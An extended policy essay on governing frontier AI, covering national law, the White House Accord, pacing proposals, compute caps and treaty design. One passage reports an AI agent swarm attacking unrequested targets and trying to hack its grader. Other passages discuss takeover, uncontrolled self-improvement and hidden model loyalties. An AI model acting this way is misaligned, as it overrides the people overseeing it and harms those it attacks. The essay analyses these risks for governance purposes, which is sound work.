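The economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* offers a way to test the argument. It sorts global public goods by whose efforts they depend on. These goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped to provide them. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, because the virus could spread again from the last infected place. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one capable country. Slowing climate change depends on all countries' combined efforts.

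If country *i* provides protection *qᵢ*, the world's protection is the smallest *qᵢ* in the smallpox case, the largest in the asteroid case and the sum in the climate case. Suppose three countries' screening rules catch 99, 90 and 50 percent of dangerous DNA orders. An attacker who can order from any of them will choose the third. Raising the third country's rate to 90 percent would cut the share of dangerous orders that get through from 50 percent to 10, while raising the first country's rate to 99.9 percent would make the world no safer.

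Misuse, dominance and stability each include dangers of all three kinds:

| | Misuse | Dominance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laxest state decides | An attacker orders DNA from a country without screening | A firm moves its data centres to the country that regulates it least | One nuclear power lets software launch its missiles |
| One capable state can protect all | A government pays to repair software that the whole world uses | A government publishes a reliable test for hidden loyalties in AI models | The leading state slows a leap in capability that no other state could make |
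| Total effort counts | Countries secure computers that criminals could hijack for attacks elsewhere | Middle-sized countries build computing capacity that the leader doesn't control | Navies keep AI-run vessels out of disputed waters |

No treaty is needed where one state can protect everyone. The United States has enough reason to repair the software its hospitals use, and other countries benefit without contributing. This argument is weaker for stability, because a leading country that slows down has to convince its rival that it really has. A domestic law with published test results might be more convincing than a promise, though the rival would still wonder about secret military projects.

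When security depends on the combined effort of all countries, national measures help, but countries will probably do too little. Each pays the full cost of securing its own computers, while much of the benefit goes to people abroad. A treaty could correct this, and so could a fund through which rich countries pay for repairs in poor ones.

National regulation and company commitments most clearly fail to replace a treaty where everyone's risk depends on the country with the weakest rules. A country can screen every DNA order at home and still suffer an epidemic that began with an order abroad. A country with a large market could make screening a condition of trade, but that only works on countries that need access to that market.

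As AI gets cheaper, national regulation can also stop being enough to contain a danger. When only two countries can train a model that helps novices make pathogens, their governments can stop it from spreading. Once 50 countries can train one, whether it spreads depends on the country with the laxest rules. National regulation is therefore most effective early, and governments that wait until it stops working before they negotiate will have to negotiate with many more countries.

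Barrett has a separate category for mutual restraint, in which countries agree not to do something. A race for military AI fits that category better than any of the three in the table, because each state would like the others to hold back but can't make them do so through its own law.

### What existing rules cover

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits:

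- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for models that break into systems without permission.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

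The Accord is voluntary, though its signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the Accord as deliberately light-touch self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet every December deadline before anyone had audited a model.

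These promises address misuse and loss of control. They don't limit how capable a model may become, how quickly, or who may own it, so they do little about dominance or a sudden shift of power. The signatories also don't include Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3, or any other Chinese developer. If the level of risk depends on the laxest developer, the Accord leaves out some of the developers that matter most.

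The European Union's AI Act is binding. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties. This supports the claim that ordinary law can be corrected quickly, but it also shows how quickly a government can retreat from it.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, and it can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Foreign companies that sell in Europe must comply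 too. But a company that keeps a model for its own use outside Europe can largely avoid the Act, which also excludes AI made only for military or national security purposes.

In the United States, the main binding rules on frontier models come from states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned companies from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments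 that removed the ban.

| | Rules on use or release | Rules on development | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses and regulates high-risk ones | Testing, risk reduction and security for models offered in Europe | Fines and withdrawal from the market |
| California SB 53 | Safety report when a model is released | Published safety plan and reports on risks from internal use | Fines |
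| New York RAISE Act | Disclosures about released models | Published safety plan and incident reports | Fines |
| White House Accord | None beyond monitoring and audits | Monitoring and audits during training | None |

All of these rules let a company build whatever it likes, provided that it tests and reports as the law requires. That reflects what legislators wanted, and nothing in the nature of national law prevents them from going further. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a large model down before they began training it. In another field, British law has forbidden scientists since 1990 to keep human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and many countries adopted the same limit without a treaty. (No government thought it could win a war by growing embryos for longer, which made that limit much easier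 to accept.)

### Pacing by law

"Pacing" has become the usual name for limits that slow AI without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening a curve, with society letting AI advance faster when security and resilience are good and more slowly when the next advance would overwhelm its institutions. This reason for slowing down doesn't assume misalignment, since a court or school can struggle to keep up even with perfectly obedient AI. But Leicht adds that nobody agrees how pacing would work, and that a government in a hurry may adopt a flawed method.

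Amodei's reasons depend more on misalignment. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

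Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He also wants to give society more time to decide how people should use AI, which would be a reason to slow down even if alignment were easy.

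The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns this into an outline for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. According to the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block its training as well as its release. Evaluators would work inside the company, and the company would have to wait before using a newly trained model to help improve its successor. Companies could not go ahead with models that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh describes the powers to block models as close to a licence to train. A single country could therefore limit development as strictly as many treaty proposals would, though its rules would not reach developers abroad.

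Amodei wants the waiting period to last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for capabilities research, during which it still allows safety and security work. A 14-day wait would have little effect today. If a new model doubles the speed of research, 14 days with the old model achieve as much as seven with the new one, so the company loses about a week. The rule would matter much more if models could build their successors in days. If each model helped build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 successive models a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four.

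If AI were obedient, some of these rules would be easier to justify than others. Testing for biological and hacking abilities would clearly still be justified, because it addresses misuse. Amodei was already asking for such tests to be compulsory in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Embedded evaluators could check models for hidden loyalties to a company's owner as well as for misalignment. The waiting period is justified mainly by fear of losing control, but it would also make a sudden lead less likely. That would reduce rivals' temptation to attack first, provided they could see that the company was observing the waiting period.

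Fear of dominance makes Amodei less willing to slow down. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls on China. His plan therefore slows American companies only as much as they can slow without losing their lead.

He also believes that people can build AI safely with enough care. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this more than he argues for it. An alignment pessimist, who doubts this, would find the whole plan too weak, because 90 extra days with a system nobody knows how to control may not be enough to learn how.

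### A ceiling measured by perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, writes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, which his waiting period would limit, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it becomes.

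Reece quotes a reason for the ceiling meant to hold "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI". Altman and Brockman write that a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. This looks contradictory if alignment means reliably doing what the operators intend, because an aligned system would stop when its operators told it to.

Operators can keep the power to give orders but lose the ability to judge the results. A finance ministry's AI system might recommend a budget every year, for example. The recommendations always work, and after a while nobody can follow the reasoning. The minister may reject any of them but has no basis for doing so. This problem could arise even if the AI were aligned, and it is separate from misuse, dominance and war. A less restrictive remedy than a treaty would be a rule forbidding governments to act on advice nobody can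 check. But a country that followed this rule might make decisions more slowly than a rival that didn't, so it could have trouble keeping the rule on its own.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A common ceiling could help competition, because trailing companies would have time to reach it while the leader waited. But a leader with far more chips could still run far more copies of a model at the ceiling.

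The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p₁*, …, *pₙ* to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, though in practice developers count fragments of words. One that gives each a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

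One clear advantage of perplexity over a compute cap is that it reflects better training methods as well as extra compute, at least in the main training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity a better guide than compute for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing.

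Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, doesn't count towards the score.

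GLM-5.3 supports Kaplan's objection. All its gains over its predecessor came from later training, so the two models would have had the same score under a perplexity limit, even though the newer one is skilled at hacking. A limit meant to prevent misuse would therefore have to include direct tests of dangerous skills.

Kaplan says he wants a limit because alignment is uncertain, which in his view makes it essential to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. OpenAI's first threshold has a similar purpose. It would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Faisal adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the company measured them on its own internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who came up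 with the proposal, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies.

These difficulties might be manageable if somebody were in charge of the measurements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't include a first limit, a body to check compliance or consequences for companies that break the rules, all of which a legislature could supply.

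### Moving compute away from research

A more detailed plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let companies own as many chips as they like but limit the share they could use to make AI more capable (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*).

Each company would log every job its chips run, with the type of work, the user and the chip-hours. AI systems and people would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research, including safety. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely rapid progress driven by AI that improves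 AI) by a year.

The cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes to research, so the absolute amount can keep growing. Lowering the share from 64 percent to 15 percent cuts research compute to less than a quarter. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Forethought assumed for additional chips, research compute would return to its original amount in about 1.6 years. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap, but a government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage.

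Sorting the jobs would be difficult. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit they can't define the category precisely. A company would have a strong motive to describe ambitious research as customer service or safety work. Some companies may accept part of the scheme voluntarily, though. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

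Larsen and Dean's main reason for domestic pacing is misalignment. They think the year gained would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

The disclosures would be useful even if AI were obedient, because they would make a rush for superintelligence harder to hide. The cap would help less. Attackers could keep using existing models, and more people might have access to those models because companies would move compute from research to customers. Capping every company at the same percentage also would not close the gap between a large company and a small one.

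### Who watches the companies

Critics of pacing disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose severe fines.

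Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic matched its own salaries, which he has seen advertised at around $400,000 for entry-level jobs, the evaluators would depend on the company they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply to work there. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

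This objection applies directly to the White House Accord, in which each company chooses its own auditor. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's November outline, which proposes a law and would let public agencies stop a training run. Karpf would probably answer that the law would still follow Anthropic's existing practices and so favour Anthropic, which may be true. A national legislature could reduce the conflict of interest without a treaty by charging the companies a fee and having a public agency choose and pay the auditors.

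A different objection follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI changes the economy gradually, because companies need time to reorganise their work. If they are right, AI's effects depend less on its capability than on how companies adopt it, and governments would do better to invest in resilience than to limit capability. Most work on resilience is national, which gives some support to people who doubt the need for a treaty.

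This objection is strongest for the economy. It applies partly to dominance, since a government also has to reorganise its army before better AI makes it much stronger. It doesn't apply to misuse, because attackers have nothing to reorganise.

### Slowing down alone

Many people object that a company or country that limits itself falls behind, and those proposing the limits mostly agree. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that careful companies don't lose out.

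Anthropic's latest delay is an example. In November the company postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to Parekh, Amodei said six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

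The delay probably makes much less difference to the field as a whole, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all of its competitors' work continue. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for Anthropic, since better security makes theft of its next model less likely.

A national law would prevent American companies from overtaking each other by ignoring the limit, but they would still face competition from China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's delay that applied only in the United States could use up the whole lead. Suppose American companies have six times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both spend 64 percent of it on capabilities research. If Larsen and Dean's cap lowered that share to 15 percent for American companies only, their advantage in research compute would fall from six to one to about 1.4 to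 one.

This calculation may overstate the loss. Chinese developers learn from published American research and sometimes from the answers of American models, so they might slow down too if there were less to copy. They would still have to serve their customers with fewer chips. But few American officials would risk a year's lead on that possibility.

How serious the loss is depends on the reason for the limit. Someone worried about American dominance would see a smaller lead as an improvement. Someone worried about war might welcome a smaller lead if it made China feel less threatened, or fear it if Washington then saw itself as the declining power. An American limit alone would do little against misuse, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

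Governments have an option between acting alone and ratifying a treaty. A legislature could pass a limit that takes effect only when certain other countries adopt an equivalent one, and that lapses if they abandon it. Each country could still correct the technical details itself. But the United States and China would each have to know whether the other was enforcing its law, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company. They would want to see the compute records or have their own inspector present, which would bring back much of the verification that national regulation was supposed to avoid.

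## Whether one treaty can rest on different reasons

A treaty needs the consent of governments that may fear different things. Scher and colleagues say misalignment is the main reason for the halt they propose, but they also expect a halt to reduce misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states. They therefore think people who don't worry about misalignment may support one too.

A halt would probably help with misuse, dominance and instability, but it may not be the best justified remedy for them. Closing every road would reduce drunk driving, yet hardly anyone who worries about drunk driving asks for that. A coalition that supports a halt only because it would help may lose members as soon as somebody offers them a less drastic remedy.

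### Adding up the reasons

A supporter of the halt could answer that several modest reasons can together justify it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict training cap deprives the world of 10 units of benefits but avoids 5 units of harm from misuse, 4 from dominance and 4 from instability. None of these reductions in harm would justify the cap alone, but together they come to 13, so the cap leaves the world 3 units better off.

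The comparison changes if narrower measures are available. Suppose that release limits, rules on the balance of compute and advance notice of large training runs would together avoid 9 of the 13 units of harm and add only 3. They would leave the world 6 units better off, which is a larger gain than the cap offers.

If misalignment adds 8 units of expected harm that only the cap would avoid, the cap is worth 11 and the narrower measures are still worth 6. The other reasons matter here, because avoiding those 8 units alone would not justify a cost of 10. So Scher and colleagues have a point that someone moderately worried about misalignment can reasonably support a cap partly because of its other benefits. But in this example the cap is better only if the expected harm from misalignment is above 3 units, so someone who puts it at zero should choose the narrower measures.

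### If researchers solved alignment tomorrow

To see which clauses depend on misalignment, suppose researchers solve alignment and prove to every government that their method works. All developers adopt it, so every AI system does what its operators intend. Attackers, rivalries and chip factories stay as they are.

Even if alignment turned out to be easy, Scher and colleagues would not lift their halt immediately, because they think world leaders would want at least several years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and unemployment. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but it doesn't show that each clause of their draft would still be needed.

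**The training cap** would lose the most support, because a responsible developer could now control what it built. Someone worried about dominance could still object to one company building superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimate that between one and ten people might control such a system, and perfect obedience would make those people more powerful. This is a serious argument for a temporary ceiling near the current frontier until governments have agreed who will control the next systems, but a poor one for banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far below that frontier. Someone worried about war would prefer a speed limit, and someone worried about misuse would look first to release limits and better security.

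The research ban would be even harder to defend. Slower research would keep dangerous abilities expensive to develop for longer and make a sudden leap less likely, but governments would have to monitor thousands of researchers to enforce the ban. The ban could also make dominance worse, because the leading companies would keep the methods they already had while outsiders were legally barred from discovering them.

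**The chip registry** would still be useful for large sites. States can't limit each other's total compute, or how fast it grows, without knowing where most of it is. But they would no longer need to find every cluster above 16 H100s, because a state that fears being overtaken can ignore clusters only slightly larger than that.

Inspections would continue for similar reasons, though inspectors would look for different things. They would count chips, search for secret projects and check how well companies guard their models' weights. Few people would still want them to check that a training run uses only approved methods. They might still have to read some code, because a model could be perfectly aligned with its developer's chief executive and hide that loyalty.

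The case for limiting open-weight models barely depends on misalignment. It might even get stronger if alignment were solved, because terrorists would have more reliable models too.

**A rule on military use** would also be justified without the fear of misaligned AI, because an obedient system can still be wrong. It might misread a radar signal and report a missile attack, so a person should check before anyone retaliates. Requiring human approval also gives soldiers and officials a chance to refuse an illegal order.

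Shared access would become easier to justify. An alignment pessimist has good reason not to give more countries a system that nobody can control. The proof would remove that objection, though the risk of theft and misuse would remain.

The table summarises how well each reason supports each clause. Solving alignment would empty the second column.

| Clause | Alignment pessimism | Misuse | Dominance | Stability |
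|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Strong | Weak while access limits work | Weak, and **conflicts** if it protects leaders | Weak, since a speed limit fits better |
| Research ban | Strong | Some | **Conflicts**, by preserving leaders' methods | Some |
| Chip registry | Strong, including small clusters | Weak | Strong for large sites | Strong for large sites, but **conflicts** if it gives attackers a target list |
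| Inspections | Strong | Some, mainly for weight security | Strong | Strong, but **conflicts** if they expose military secrets |
| Open-weight limits | Strong | Strong | **Conflicts**, by keeping models exclusive | Mixed |
| Human control of weapons | Some | Little | Some | Strong |
| Shared access | **Conflicts**, except as a reward for joining | **Conflicts** | Strong | Some |

The strict training cap is central to the pessimists' treaty, but only the fear of misaligned AI strongly supports it. The registry and inspections have much wider support, provided that negotiators can agree on how small a site to include. Limits on open-weight models would unite two groups that otherwise want very different treaties, but would probably lose the support of the people who most fear concentrated power.

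### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who disagree about fundamental principles can still settle a dispute. They agree on the result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without trying to resolve the deeper question. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein was mainly concerned with courts, but he thought such agreements help keep a diverse society stable and let people show each other respect.

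Agreement can also be incomplete when people accept a principle but disagree about what follows from it. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes Sunstein's example that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. The vague understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is an agreement of this kind.

A chip registry is closer to the agreements Sunstein recommended. One government might sign because it fears rogue AI and another because it fears American supremacy, and inspectors could count the chips without knowing why either signed. Diplomats would waste time by insisting that governments first agree on their reasons.

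However, a treaty has to keep working as AI changes, whereas a judge can decide one case and leave the next to somebody else. Suppose better training methods make every permitted model more capable. Someone who fears misaligned AI would want to lower the cap to keep capability constant, but someone who joined to prevent dominance may not mind more capable models if every state has them. The members can't resolve this disagreement from the cap alone, so they have to discuss why they set it.

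### When to relax the limits

That discussion becomes unavoidable when somebody wants to end the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies what achievement would end it. Most of their exit clauses cover members that want to leave before the treaty has met its goal. An AI treaty needs more than this because members would give up large benefits under the limits and will want to know how to get them back.

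Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which allow members to raise a limit, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. He expects a compute cap to rise gradually in a series of steps, and he judges possible conditions by four criteria, given here in the order he ranks them. A condition should show accurately whether the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving states a plausible way out if they change their minds. Members should be able to verify that it has been met, and preferably it should have worked in earlier treaties.

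These criteria conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but that is little evidence of whether AI has become safer. Finke rates only "progress in preparedness" highly for accuracy, which covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand AI's effects. Such progress is harder to verify, and he doesn't think anyone yet knows how best to measure it.

Accuracy also requires the members to agree on why they limited AI, which is what an incompletely theorised agreement lets them avoid. Delegating the decision to experts wouldn't solve the problem. Finke points out that a government might give more weight to mass unemployment while the experts give more to rogue AI, so they could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to relax the cap.

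He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

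Postponement makes sense for the technical part of the problem, since researchers should understand alignment better in five years, but it may make the political part harder. When governments sign, they can't be sure who will be ahead in year five, so each has some reason to accept fair terms. Once they know, the country that is ahead will want terms that favor it.

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the halt they propose. Alignment researchers would have a record of solving relevant problems over several years, and experts would agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls would limit misuse and proliferation, and a global project would develop AI cautiously under international monitoring. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentrated power and instability. So even a treaty written by people pessimistic about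 alignment might not end when alignment is solved, and each added requirement gives someone a reason to prolong it.

### A disagreement in year four

Suppose two states, A and B, have signed a treaty that caps AI training. A is ahead in AI and signed because it feared losing control of AI. B has a fifth as much compute and signed because it feared A. In the fourth year, researchers announce that they have solved alignment, and scientists in both countries agree.

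A wants to lift the cap and develop new medicines. But B expects A to build superintelligence first, and the proof only confirms that this superintelligence would obey A, so B thinks the main danger has grown.

Which state gets its way depends on what happens if they can't agree. If A and B were the two council members in the draft by Scher and colleagues, B could use its veto to keep the cap in place indefinitely, and A could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement ends after five years unless the members extend it, so A could refuse an extension and wait another year. Both states can see this before they sign, so B will want a treaty that continues by default and A one that expires.

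A and B might still find a bargain. Suppose lifting the cap is worth 10 to A, while B gains benefits worth 4 but loses security worth 9, leaving it 5 worse off. If A gave B something worth 6, such as chips or a share in its best models, both would gain. But B has to worry that A will stop sharing once the cap is gone. The same difficulty in making believable promises can lead a declining state to attack a rising one.

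A could reduce B's worry by handing over chips before the cap rises. The treaty might raise the cap in five steps, with A delivering a fifth of the chips before each one. A would risk only a fifth of the chips if B refused to let the cap rise. Chips are better than a promise of access to A's models, because A can't take chips back later.

Without such a bargain, B may not admit why it opposes A. B could say instead that the proof of alignment is incomplete, which would sound better, and could probably find a scientist who agreed. Finke expects some people to spend money to keep an agreement in place after it is safe to relax it, just as companies will spend money to end it too early. The scientific question could become a proxy for a quarrel about power, and governments would find it harder to learn whether alignment had been solved.

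Conversely, if A and B had equal compute by year four but nobody had solved alignment, B might be ready to lift the cap while A still thought doing so was too dangerous.

Drafters could avoid some of this by giving each clause its own condition for ending. The training cap would end when alignment was solved, and limits on open-weight models would end when defences against particular attacks were ready. Rules on the balance of compute would last as long as the rivalry. Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different parts of their draft in practice, as happened with nuclear weapons.

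But separate exits weaken B's position. B may have accepted intrusive inspections only because the treaty also held A back, and it would lose that protection when the cap ended. B should therefore insist that the cap can't rise until the rules on the balance of compute are working. The alignment and dominance questions would still be separate, but A couldn't avoid the dominance question by answering the alignment one.

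### Using misuse as cover

Mixed reasons can also damage a coalition before anyone signs. Toner often hears people argue for strict nonproliferation because of hackers and terrorists. When she questions them, many turn out to be at least as worried about AI takeover. They also expect such fast progress that the restrictions would matter only briefly, and they may actually want something fairly modest, such as delaying open releases by a year or two.

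Toner suspects these advocates talk about terrorists because takeover sounds "wacky" and stopping terrorists sounds respectable. Listeners then hear a proposal for permanent, invasive controls that probably wouldn't stop terrorists. She calls misuse a "fig leaf" in such cases and thinks the advocates would be more credible if they made the argument they actually believe.

One reply is that political coalitions nearly always contain people with different motives. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, notes that Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025. So did Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They are unlikely to agree about much else, but they can all sincerely support the same policy.

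This is a good defence of coalitions, but Toner's complaint is about individuals who give a reason that isn't their own. A labour union that supports a cap to protect jobs and a scientist who supports it to prevent extinction can both be honest. A scientist who fears extinction but talks only about bioterrorism invites people to propose DNA screening, and will then have to explain why that isn't enough.

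One way to test an argument is to ask whether the speaker would accept a less burdensome measure that dealt with the stated danger. If somebody says a cap is necessary because of pathogens but would still want it after every pathogen had a vaccine, pathogens aren't their main reason. Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by being open about their main motive, and so does Miotti, whose case for a ban is based on loss of control.

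Some governments that would sign a treaty against terrorism won't sign one against superintelligence, so being candid about the treaty's purpose means losing them. But a government that was told the treaty is about terrorism may leave when it finds an easier way to deal with terrorists, or refuse to pay for inspections that make little sense for that purpose. A coalition can survive such misunderstandings more easily if it only has to win one vote than if it has to maintain a treaty for years.

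### What Plan A rests on

The most detailed attempt to address several fears in one deal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the deal works mainly by having inspectors from each country monitor the other's data centres while the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment.

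The plan's clauses have quite different purposes:

| Clause | Main reasons for it |
|---|---|
| Slowly rising ceiling on capability | Loss of control, and time for other countries to catch up |
| Publication of training methods | Safety research, hidden loyalties, monopoly and easier verification |
| No release of frontier weights | Secret projects and misuse |
| Destruction of new data centres if the deal fails | A faster and more dangerous race afterwards |
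| Limits on AI-driven economic growth | One country outgrowing and overpowering another |
| Regular payments to citizens | Job losses and concentrated wealth |

The limits on growth are the clearest example of a clause that has little to do with misalignment, because even perfectly obedient AI could make one country's economy far outgrow another's. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

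Concerns other than misalignment also strongly support the publication rule. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, compares the rule to listing ingredients on food. If a company says its model is honest, outsiders can examine how the company trained it and look for hidden biases. Competitors can also copy the methods, which makes a monopoly less likely.

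Plan A requires developers to publish much of the research that MIRI's draft would ban. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that full publication would let secret projects use about 38 percent of all progress in capability. Keeping researchers in near-total isolation would cut this to 7 percent, but the outside world would then get almost none of the information it needs to judge safety. Someone who mainly fears a secret project would therefore choose isolation, while someone who mainly fears the few people in charge of the official projects would choose publication.

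Misuse plays a small part in Plan A. Kokotajlo puts it last of five major problems and would deal with it mostly by strengthening defences, training models to refuse dangerous requests and keeping weights private. In a published reply to a critic, one of the plan's authors said it would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights.

Kokotajlo argues that almost everyone should want the deal because of concentrated power alone, even if they don't take loss of control seriously, and that fear of a world war is a third sufficient reason. His argument is persuasive for countries that are behind and for ordinary citizens. But the plan, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, makes an exception for "the people in whom the power would concentrate by default". The American president and the heads of the leading companies are among them, and the deal needs the president's signature.

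Friedman makes a similar objection about the United States and China in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. China would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States would find hardest to make. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to China. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in some of its advantage in compute, and that negotiators could adjust the terms. That might work, but a Chinese official worried about dominance would most want to remove the American advantage in compute.

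Solving alignment early would remove the main reason for Plan A's ceiling, but not the only one. Kokotajlo expects the slower pace and open research to let other companies and countries reach the frontier. If the ceiling were lifted, a country with far more chips could still pull ahead, even if the methods stayed public. People worried about dominance would therefore still want some limit on speed, while those who had worried only about losing control would no longer need one.

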